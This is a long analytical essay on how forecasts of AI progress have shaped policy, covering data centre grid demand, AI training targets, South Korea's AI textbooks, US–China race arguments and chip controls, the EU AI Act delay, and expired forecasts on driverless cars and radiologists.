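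Boswall, in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, argues that data centres could lower other people's bills instead, because they would share the fixed costs of the network. He calculates that other customers would save about £1.8 billion a year if British capacity grew from 1.6 GW to 6 GW. He assumes the growth would use an extra 45 terawatt-hours a year, but the added 4.4 GW would use only about 39 even if it ran constantly. His figure may include cooling, though the extra use would be about 27 if data centres ran at 70% of capacity, as PJM assumes. The saving also depends on network costs staying fixed, but Ofgem expects large projects to need expensive new lines. Households could gain if data centres use spare capacity, but could lose if the network is expanded for data centres that never open.

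### Actual growth in computing

AI computing is growing fast, so the requests are not all speculation. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023.

Electricity use grows more slowly than computing because newer chips do more work with the same power. If chips became 1.5 times as efficient each year, 2.5 times as much computing would need about 1.7 times as much electricity. The forecast PJM accepted implies that large-customer demand will grow by about a third each year until 2030, and the utilities' requests imply growth of nearly half. Epoch AI's figures don't rule out either rate, but chip sales don't show where the data centres will be or whether the growth will continue.

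The size of individual projects is another reason for doubt. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in the United States, with 946 MW of computing equipment. Britain's queue contains 40 projects of 500 MW or more, and the largest request is for about 1,500 MW.

### Ten million workers by 2030

The British government wants to train 10 million workers, roughly three in ten of the workforce, in AI skills by 2030, and its courses are free to every adult. It restated this aim in November 2026, when the MP Catherine Fookes asked about entry-level jobs. In his reply, the minister Andrew Western also wrote that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", but that the government was watching for the effects it expected (Fookes and Western, 2026, *Employment*).

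The two statements are compatible. Training takes time, so a government that waited for mass unemployment before writing courses would help people too late. Most of those 10 million will probably keep their jobs and use AI in them, so the training is useful even if AI replaces few workers.

The target is weak because it sets a date and a number of workers but no result. A worker who finishes a one-hour online course and one who retrains for a year could both count towards the 10 million. The government could meet its target without anyone becoming more productive or finding a better job.

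Evidence from older programmes suggests that useful training takes time to show results. *What Works?* (2018), by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, reviewed more than 200 studies of schemes to help people into work. On average the schemes had almost no effect on employment in the short run, but the effect grew two to three years after people finished, and it was larger for schemes that built skills. By that pattern, someone who finishes a course in 2030 might not benefit until 2032 or 2033. Most of the schemes were for unemployed people, so they are weak evidence about short AI courses for people with jobs.

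AI courses can also go out of date quickly. A 2024 lesson on writing chatbot instructions is of limited use to someone supervising AI agents in 2026. Short courses are easy to rewrite, but a degree or apprenticeship commits students to several years of training for a job that may have changed by the time they finish.

According to the same answer, the 2026 Budget includes £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute, which will study AI's effects so that the government can respond to shocks in the labour market. This is small compared with the cost of retraining people for jobs that don't appear. The institute could show which occupations are actually losing work. It would also be valuable to compare people who took the AI courses with similar people who did not, and to follow both groups over time. Otherwise, the government may know by 2030 how many people it trained but very little about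 whether the training helped them.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

In January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, South Korea's education ministry announced that schools would use AI textbooks from 2025. The textbooks were to adapt lessons to each pupil. The ministry set the deadline before it knew how the textbooks would work.

South Korea's state auditors later found that the ministry had made the decision in seven internal meetings. It held 22 meetings after the announcement, but didn't ask pupils, parents or teachers whether they wanted the textbooks, when to introduce them or whether to make them compulsory. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program*, publishers began work in August 2023 but didn't receive important technical standards until December. They then had to redesign their systems, with about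 15 months left before the launch.

By the start of 2025, the ministry had postponed the science and social studies textbooks until 2027 and held back those for Korean and home economics, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). It had also set aside $760 million over three years to train teachers. But the English, mathematics and information science textbooks kept their 2025 date, and no school piloted the textbooks first.

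In January 2025, two months before the launch, the ministry dropped its plan to make every school use the textbooks that year and let schools choose. This probably prevented a larger failure. Even in the schools that chose the textbooks, only 8.1% of pupils on average used them on more than ten days between March and the end of May, and 60% never logged in. In a survey of 513 English and mathematics teachers at these schools, 85.5% had never used them or had stopped. The most common reason teachers gave was that the textbooks offered little more than a paper textbook on a screen.

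Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* also reports software faults and factual errors in class. It puts the cost at more than 1.2 trillion won (about £650 million) of public money and another 800 billion won from publishers.

On 4 August 2025 parliament changed the textbooks' legal status from official textbooks to optional teaching material. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, calls the vote a heavy blow to a flagship reform of the previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and reports that publishers warned of layoffs. Because the government had changed, the vote is weak evidence about the textbooks themselves. The low use is better evidence because the auditors measured it before the vote, but three months is too short to show whether regular users learned more.

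The textbooks disappointed the teachers who had them, even though language models improved greatly between January 2023 and March 2025. The ministry had planned around the date when the technology would be ready and left too little time for publishers to build a good product or for teachers to find a use for it.

The ministry also estimated that subscription fees would rise every year, from 336 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion won in 2028. It expected local education offices to pay them but had not consulted those offices. A pilot in 5% of schools might have cost about 17 billion won in fees for the first year, and could have revealed the low use before the ministry committed the rest of the money. In December 2025 the auditors told the ministry to test new kinds of textbook in pilots, settle the technical standards before inviting publishers to apply, and consult local offices before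 requiring them to pay.

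## Regulation and national security

People can use short AI timelines to argue for or against new laws. In September 2024 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told a hearing on AI oversight that AGI was "here and now—one to three years has been the latest prediction". A year earlier he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced models. *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, quotes Blumenthal and reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Donald Trump in January 2025 to expect AGI within his term. OpenAI then sent the new administration a list of requests, including faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the document and used it to support every proposal. The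 Wire China adds that AI companies have used the same argument to ask for an end to state regulation.

### Two arguments from one date

The case for leaving AI companies free usually takes this form:

1. Within a few years, AI will be powerful enough to settle the contest between the United States and China.
2. The country that builds it first will keep its advantage.
3. Regulation would slow American companies enough for China to build it first.
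4. Losing to China would do more harm than unregulated American AI.

The conclusion is that the government should not regulate American AI companies until they have won. The case for regulating at once starts from nearly the same date:

1. Within a few years, AI will be able to cause catastrophic harm.
2. Nobody could undo some of that harm, so a government can't wait for it to happen before writing rules.
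3. Rules written now would reduce the danger, although the systems they cover don't exist yet.

In both arguments, the predicted date limits only how long a government can wait, while whether a law is a good idea depends on the other premises. If a law takes two years to pass and enforce, a government has one year to decide when the danger is three years away, and eight years when it is ten years away.

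The race argument depends most on the second premise. If the leader's advantage lasts only six months, coming second does little harm, and American companies have time for a few weeks of safety tests. The argument also depends on the fourth premise, which politicians seldom state as plainly as Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, who said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

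The argument for regulation is weakest at its third premise. In 2023 the Biden administration set reporting rules for AI models based mainly on how much computing power was used to train them. A year later, much of the progress in AI came from letting models reason longer before answering, and the rules' measure doesn't count the computing power used for that.

The race argument does not always favour free markets. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes Washington's version as maximum acceleration at home combined with maximum denial of chips to China. Denying China chips heavily restricts American chip makers.

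The expected date of AGI matters most for decisions about drastic measures. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) warned that leaders who expected AGI by 2027 might nationalise laboratories or shut out foreign researchers. He argued that with another ten years, they could instead work on safety and build trust with rivals. His technical case against AGI by 2027 now looks weak, since it relied on the claim that language models can't reason. But his point about drastic measures holds for any date, because a government with more time can try reversible steps first.

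### Whether the leader would stay ahead

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (May 2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson criticise the idea of a lasting lead. They argue that competition in AI has no end point like the Moon landing, which ended the space race, and that a leader's discoveries quickly help its rivals. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

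Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the knowledge is embedded in factories and skilled staff. This is a stronger argument for controlling exports of chip-making equipment than for exempting AI models from safety rules.

A lead in AI could also last if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two laboratories each double their models' abilities every four months, and the second is eight months behind. The leader's models will always be four times as capable, but the follower will reach any given level eight months later. Now suppose AI research assistants cut the leader's doubling time to two months while the follower's stays at four. After a year, the leader's models are 32 times as capable as the follower's, and the follower is 20 months behind instead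 of eight.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would give a durable lead, because shortages of chips and electricity would slow the leader and rivals would soon have self-improving systems too. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This makes a durable lead a more serious possibility, but rivals may be able to speed up in the same way.

The third premise of the race argument is that China is trying to build AGI first. Transformer found no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, which is mostly about using AI across industry. In its latest five-year plan, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do say they want AGI, but Transformer reports that they have much less money to spend on it than American laboratories do.

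American officials have heard unsupported versions of this claim before. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

### Chip controls and what Biden's advisers believed

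Officials would probably have imposed the first large US restrictions on chip sales to China, in October 2022, even if they had expected AGI to arrive twenty years later than they did. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI and helped design the restrictions, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". At the time, the administration justified them by pointing to other uses of the chips, including nuclear weapons and code-breaking.

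Transformer and The Wire China both report that the wish to reach AGI before China partly motivated Biden's chip policy. Buchanan has a reason to say in hindsight that his policy was sound whatever happened. But Transformer also says that belief in imminent AGI spread among senior officials after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the first controls. Buchanan and his colleagues already believed that computing power would decide who led in AI, but that is different from expecting AGI by a particular year.

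On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls on advanced chips and also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). On the same day, when reporters asked Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, for the greatest threat to national security, he named the "breathtaking speed" of AI (Washington Examiner, *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*, 2025). Days later he told Axios that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed.

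The expectation that AI would soon transform society probably made such a broad rule seem more urgent, but Sullivan's remarks don't prove it. He had said in September 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, and that aim alone could explain the rule.

The best evidence of what officials believed is Buchanan's March 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*. Buchanan said that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office. Klein expected it in two to three years and asked why nobody could say what to do about such a large change. Buchanan replied that an official could expect the change soon and still have no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He called the chip controls a "robustly good thing" that would buy time.

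He was less clear about what he expected to arrive. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) traces how the definition of AGI changed during the interview. It began as a system that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", narrowed to one that sometimes exceeds human abilities, and ended as one that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs". The interview is good evidence that a senior official thought very capable AI was close. It also suggests that the belief led to few binding rules, since Klein complained that nearly everything except the chip controls was voluntary.

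Trump's first advisers on AI provide a rough comparison, because they still saw AI as a race but did not assume that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed that assumption as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the White House's work on AI, defined winning as having the world run on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips rather than withhold them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, most of which was about to take effect.

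This suggests that chip policy depended on the date more than Buchanan allows. But the two administrations also listened to different companies. Anthropic wanted tight controls, while the chip maker Nvidia called them "misguided" and found support in the Trump White House. The policy changed again in November 2026, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

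The clearest case of a belief in AGI shaping a decision is a requirement for the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI. The Republican senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for this in July 2025, and Congress put a version of it into that year's defence act. The requirement suggests that legislators thought AGI might come fairly soon, but it is a small step, and a committee costs little if that timing turns out to be wrong.

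### A ten-year freeze on state laws

In 2025 Republicans in the US House of Representatives passed a proposal to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Its supporters talked about China but rarely mentioned AI timelines. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the freeze "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who said that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that May, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation".

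A forecast that AGI would arrive soon would have weakened the case for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. If the freeze had begun in 2025 and AGI had arrived by 2028, states could not have responded for at least another seven years. Amodei made this argument in the *New York Times* in June 2025, writing that a ten-year freeze was far too blunt because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years.

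The supporters' most practical argument was that a company selling one product in 50 states would rather follow one set of rules than 50, whether or not AI ever improves. But that is an argument for a national law, and the proposal would have blocked state laws without replacing them with one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In December 2025, Trump instead signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

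### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration took its largest step towards overseeing AI models in response to what the models could already do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with hacking. It doesn't mention AGI or give a date for future abilities. Anthropic had launched its model Mythos in April, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says the model had caused concern in Washington and Brussels.

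Under the order, government agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. Some summaries, including King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, count them back from public release instead.

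The race argument affected the details of the executive order. Trump withdrew an earlier version over concerns that it could harm American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that the government had considered a 90-day review. If a company's lead lasts four months, as OpenAI's did over DeepSeek in 2024, a 90-day review would take up about three-quarters of it and a 30-day review about a quarter.

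PPC Land compares the order to the Biden rule that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Biden's rule required companies to report their safety test results. Trump's order goes further by requesting access to the model itself, but compliance is voluntary and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

In practice the choice was less free. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that the government was now in effect licensing models. The Trump administration, whose advisers had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent, had therefore interfered more with model releases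 than the Biden administration, whose advisers expected AGI soon.

### Why the European Union postponed its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for AI products on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks decide who gets a loan. Their makers have to manage risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amendment delayed the first deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original first deadline.

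The Commission said it proposed the delay in November 2025 because preparations were late. The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve, but companies rely on technical standards to know which tests and records will satisfy it. Europe's standards bodies had missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing these standards, and some member states had failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with the new dates as a final limit. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

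Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of several dozen large European firms, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause, saying the rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. So the late standards may have been a convenient reason for the delay as well as a real one. But the Commission didn't justify the delay by saying AI was moving too fast to regulate.

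Six months before the proposal, von der Leyen had forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. If anything, that forecast would have been a reason to keep the original deadline. At the recent rate measured by METR, the length of task that AI can complete grows about twentyfold in 16 months, so employers may be using far more capable hiring systems by the time the duties apply. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which are closer to what she described, began to apply in August 2025.

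### Whether talk of AGI distorts policy

Critics have long argued that governments make worse decisions when they think about AGI. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) gives three reasons. Officials have limited time, so attention to superintelligence leaves less for privacy and discrimination. A belief that superintelligence is near can justify costly policies, such as extreme chip controls or licences that small companies can't afford. The same belief also moves decisions into security meetings that exclude civil rights groups.

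A Chatham House paper from the same year argued that governments assume a big advance is always imminent, and so treat benefits that AI might bring as equal to harms it has already done. One national strategy, for example, set the "potential" of algorithms to make bail and sentencing more consistent beside their known risks to human rights. The paper recommended giving failures more weight than successes when judging whether a technology is ready.

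In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". A government that expects AGI to solve climate change, for example, has an excuse to delay acting on it. The institute also blames warnings of AI catastrophe for encouraging an arms race and tighter export controls. This explanation fits the mood of January 2025 better than it fits the export controls of 2022.

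Both the AI Now Institute and Salvaggio rely on a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question did not cover when AGI might arrive, so a researcher could doubt that larger versions of the 2025 models would be enough and still expect someone to find a better method within five years. The survey therefore does not establish the claim in Salvaggio's title that most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent.

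*The Cost of the AGI Delusion* recommends that the United States treat competition with China as a marathon, including by training public employees to use AI and modernising government computer systems. It supports this by claiming that leading models still had many of their 2022 weaknesses, including shallow reasoning. That claim looks much less convincing after the mathematical results of 2026, but the advice doesn't depend on it, since a government has to learn to use AI whether or not AGI arrives by 2028.

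Buchanan agrees on that point, although he believed in the short timeline. He told ChinaTalk that he would "never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence". His example was the tank, which Britain and France developed in the First World War but Germany used to greater effect at the start of the Second. He said a lead in chips only gives a country time, and that the country gets "zero points" if it doesn't use it.

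CFG argues for taking short timelines seriously because AI can help develop better AI, it reaches users through computers they already own, and experts now expect transformation much sooner than they used to. CFG concludes that governments should prepare for the possibility of transformation within years, but warns against "reckless acceleration". This is a modest claim, which a government could accept even if it thought a later date more likely. Some of the supporting evidence is weak. CFG cites a study in which AI helped scientists discover 44% more materials, but MIT, where the author was a student, later said it had no confidence in the research.

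The hacking abilities of recent models are stronger evidence for CFG's side. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, the newer one at a median cost of $168. The test had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company would be harder to attack. Even so, the best models went from beating the easy network to beating the hardest one in under eight months, about half as long as the European delay.

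Four days later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

These results partly weaken one of O'Shaughnessy's examples. In 2023 he criticised the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies because they covered only "hypothetical" models more powerful than any that existed. Such models arrived within three years, and the tests for hacking ability that the companies had promised turned out to be useful. His complaint that the commitments did little about products already on sale was still fair.

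Hacking ability is also the kind of specific, testable risk that Salvaggio wanted policymakers to discuss instead of AGI. The June 2026 order bases its threshold on tests of that ability, so officials can apply the threshold without agreeing on what AGI means or when it will arrive.

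## Driverless cars and radiologists: two five-year forecasts that have expired

Most of the AI forecasts that governments now plan around have not reached their deadlines, so it is too early to know what effect that planning will have. The deadlines for two older forecasts have passed. In the mid-2010s, carmakers and British ministers expected driverless cars on public roads by about 2021. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would soon do better.

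A forecast can be wrong about when a technology will arrive or what form it will take. Whether either error harms anyone depends on what people did in response to the forecast.

### Driverless cars by 2021

Carmakers gave some of the firmest dates. In August 2016 Ford said cars with no steering wheel or pedals would be working for a ride-hailing service in 2021. That October Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the start-up developing their self-driving system.

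The British government, like Ford, chose 2021. Three days before the November 2017 Budget, the chancellor, Philip Hammond, said the objective was to have "fully driverless cars" in use by then with no safety attendant on board, according to Road Safety GB's *Government confirms driverless cars to be tested on UK roads in 2018* (2017). Pinsent Masons' *Budget 2017* (2017) quotes the Budget document, which said the government wanted "fully self-driving cars, without a human operator" on British roads by 2021. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, took this to be about testing. The transport ministry went further, saying such cars "will be on UK roads in as little as three years", which The Conversation's *Budget 2017* (2017) called a "bold statement".

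The aim was a wish in one document and a forecast in another, and it could mean either testing or ordinary use. It also didn't specify how many cars. One car on a public road would satisfy the Budget's wording, but a bus company or a taxi driver needs to know when there will be thousands. The government estimated that the driverless car industry would be worth £28 billion by 2035 (*UK budget aims for driverless cars by 2021* (2017)).

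### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

In October 2020, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, with nobody at the wheel. The people who predicted driverless cars by 2021 were therefore right that they would be possible somewhere by then, but they overestimated how quickly the cars would spread.

Waymo now operates in 15 American cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the previous year's total, and by February 2026 it was providing over 400,000 a week. For comparison, the New York subway carries more than three million passengers on an ordinary weekday. Waymo is still expanding, and in a single week of October it added territory in cities including Los Angeles, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square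 miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 Waymo rides there in September 2026, about 50% more than a year earlier. But from July to September, the cars had no passenger for nearly 48% of their miles, and Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times per 100 rides. The collision rate fell to six per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable data.

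Waymo still loses money. The Alphabet division that includes it had an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division also includes other businesses, and Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share.

Driverless cars are arriving even later in Europe. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that several American and Chinese cities have fully driverless passenger services but that no European city had one by October. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car.

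Britain therefore missed its aim by at least five years, if the aim was driverless cars that the public could use. Many of the wider forecasts were also wrong about the kind of service, because people had imagined a car they could buy and send anywhere, not a taxi that works inside a defined area.

### What regional planners did

Large American regions have to write transport plans that look at least 20 years ahead, so these plans are a good place to look for the effect of the forecasts. The planning researcher Erick Guerra checked the plans of the 25 largest regional planning bodies and found that only one mentioned driverless vehicles. According to Government Technology, it was Philadelphia's plan, which mentioned them in a sidebar about how uncertain the technology was.

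The planners knew about the technology. Guerra (2015, *New Research*) explains that ignorance and scepticism played only a weak role, and that most of them couldn't see how to turn something so uncertain into an investment decision. One said it was "like pondering the imponderable". Atlanta, San Francisco and Seattle had already built models of how driverless cars might change travel.

*Emerging Approaches to Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Policy and Planning* (Miller, Pendyala and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 52 regions. In autumn 2018, 31 of their plans mentioned driverless vehicles, and a year later 41 did. Only 12 of those 41 included any policies, on matters such as safety, infrastructure and data-sharing. The rest mostly listed possible effects, many of which conflicted. For example, driverless cars might free land now used for parking, or encourage people to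 live further from their work. Tucson's plan said the effects would be considerable but were "outside the scope of the current planning effort". Denver promised to monitor the technology, and Buffalo set out to include it in its travel model.

Miller and colleagues thought this was too slow and wanted more flexible ways of deciding on long-term infrastructure. They have a point about infrastructure, but it's hard to see what harm came from leaving driverless cars out of the plans. Regions have to update these plans every four years, so a region that left the cars out in 2014 had two more chances to include them before robotaxis carried many people anywhere. Guerra's forecast, that the cars would probably be on sale and driving themselves on city streets within 20 years, has held up far better than Ford's. It was also more useful to planners because it covered the life of a railway.

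### Driverless cars as an argument against railways

Opponents of public transport were less cautious about the date. In 2014 a county in Florida held a referendum on more buses and a new light rail line. Morris, in *Are Trains and Self-Driving Cars Headed for a (Political) Collision?*, quotes the state senator Jeff Brandes, who compared the plan to "designing the pony express in the world of the telegraph". Voters rejected the plan. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expected self-driving cars to go on sale within ten years and probably to dominate travel within 20, so it argued that regions planning light rail and subways were buying obsolete technology.

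By 2018 investors were giving cities the same advice. "Don't build a light rail system now," the venture capitalist Frank Chen told the *New York Times* (Badger 2018, *Pave Over the Subway?*). In the same article Randal O'Toole of the Cato Institute said that cities should put no new money into infrastructure, and that most transit agencies would be "zombie agencies" by 2030. He acknowledged that he had thought public transport wasteful long before the excitement about driverless cars, so for people like him the forecast was an additional, hopeful reason for a position they already held.

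The best reply didn't depend on when driverless cars would arrive. In Human Transit's *No, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities* (2014), the transport consultant Jarrett Walker argues that cities are short of space and that no technology changes geometry. According to Badger, a motorway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, and driverless cars might quadruple that to 8,000. At 1.5 people per car, that would be 12,000 people an hour, while the best railways carry more than 50,000. This is a strong argument for keeping the New York subway, which some futurists wanted to pave over, but a weaker one for keeping a light railway in a spread-out city, because light railways carry far fewer people.

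It's much harder to show that the argument changed what cities built. Streetsblog's *Transit Opponents Fight Ballot Measures With the Language of Tech Futurism* (2016) found opponents using it in many of the cities that voted on transport that November, which included Seattle, Los Angeles, Indianapolis, Raleigh and Detroit. Voters narrowly rejected Detroit's measure and approved those in the other four cities.

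Critics of driverless hype cite Nashville most often. In May 2018 its voters rejected a $5.4 billion plan for rail and buses by 64% to 36%. The campaign group No Tax 4 Tracks had claimed that self-driving cars and other new technology would make the system obsolete in the 15 to 20 years it would take to build, according to Apolitical's *Why hype over driverless cars could threaten the future of public transport*. But the plan had other problems. The mayor who championed it had resigned after a scandal, and critics also pointed to falling bus use (Planetizen, 2018). *Derailed* (2020), an investigation by the pro-transit group TransitCenter, mainly blames rushed and insular planning. It draws on more than 40 interviews with people involved (Fried, 2020, *How Nashville’s Ambitious Transit Plan Crashed at the Polls*).

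Even if one voter in ten had opposed the plan only because of driverless cars, it would still have lost by 54% to 46% without that argument. Nashville approved a smaller, bus-based plan in 2024, so the forecast can be blamed for at most part of a six-year delay. Waymo's taxis now run in the city, but the obsolescence that opponents predicted isn't due until the 2030s.

### A law that was ready before the cars

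One lasting result of Britain's 2021 target, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, still looks sensible. In 2018, when Parliament was already considering a bill on insurance for self-driving cars, the government asked the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review British law, to work out who should be responsible when nobody is driving. Their work led to the Act, which requires a car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver before the government authorises it as self-driving. The Act also makes a company, not the person in the seat, responsible for how the car drives.

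The Act's rules on passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that companies can now apply for a permit to carry passengers with or without a driver. By early September, no operator in London had completed even the first stage. Uber and Wayve instead used the older minicab law, which requires a licensed driver who stays legally responsible for the whole journey. The government plans full regulations for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

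If the government keeps to that, the legal work will have taken about nine years. At the same pace, a government that waited until 2024, when Waymo was already running in several American cities, would have finished in 2033. Ministers were wrong about 2021, but they started early enough because they believed it. Starting early was also cheap, since a law review costs little compared with a railway and leaves nothing half-built if the cars don't arrive.

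Arizona shows what can go wrong with less preparation. It let companies test with few rules, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Miller and colleagues report that federal investigators criticised both Uber's supervision of its safety drivers and the state's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". Better rules might not have prevented the death, but the state could have seen that test cars needed supervision without knowing when driverless taxis would become common.

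The London Assembly Transport Committee complains that the government issues the permits, while Transport for London, the city's transport authority, can only give or refuse consent. Transport for London hadn't said when it would publish guidance on how it will decide. The committee also heard that the cars on trial can't take wheelchairs, and that hesitant or unexpected manoeuvres could cause congestion and danger. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims. Lawmakers could hardly have settled these details in 2018, before anyone had used the service.

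### Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists

Hinton made his remark at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to Data Skeptic. *Is the Singularity Near?* gives the fullest wording. Hinton compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He said it was "just completely obvious that within 5 years" deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would "do better than radiologists" because it would get much more experience. He then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

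People usually leave out the last sentence, which gives a second date and makes a claim about the workforce. The five-year version expired in 2021. A commenter in the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* calculated that the ten-year version would expire in November 2026, which has now passed too.

Gans, an economist who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton's expertise covered how well AI would read images, but not what else radiologists do or how many scans hospitals would want. Whether to stop training radiologists depended on all three. None of the other AI researchers on stage objected, and Gans admits he found the argument compelling at the time.

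### More radiologists, and still too few

The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures collected by AI Forecast Ledger. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts, 4% more than the year before. Deena Mousa, in an article cited by Gans, adds that vacancy rates had never been higher and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48% above the 2015 average.

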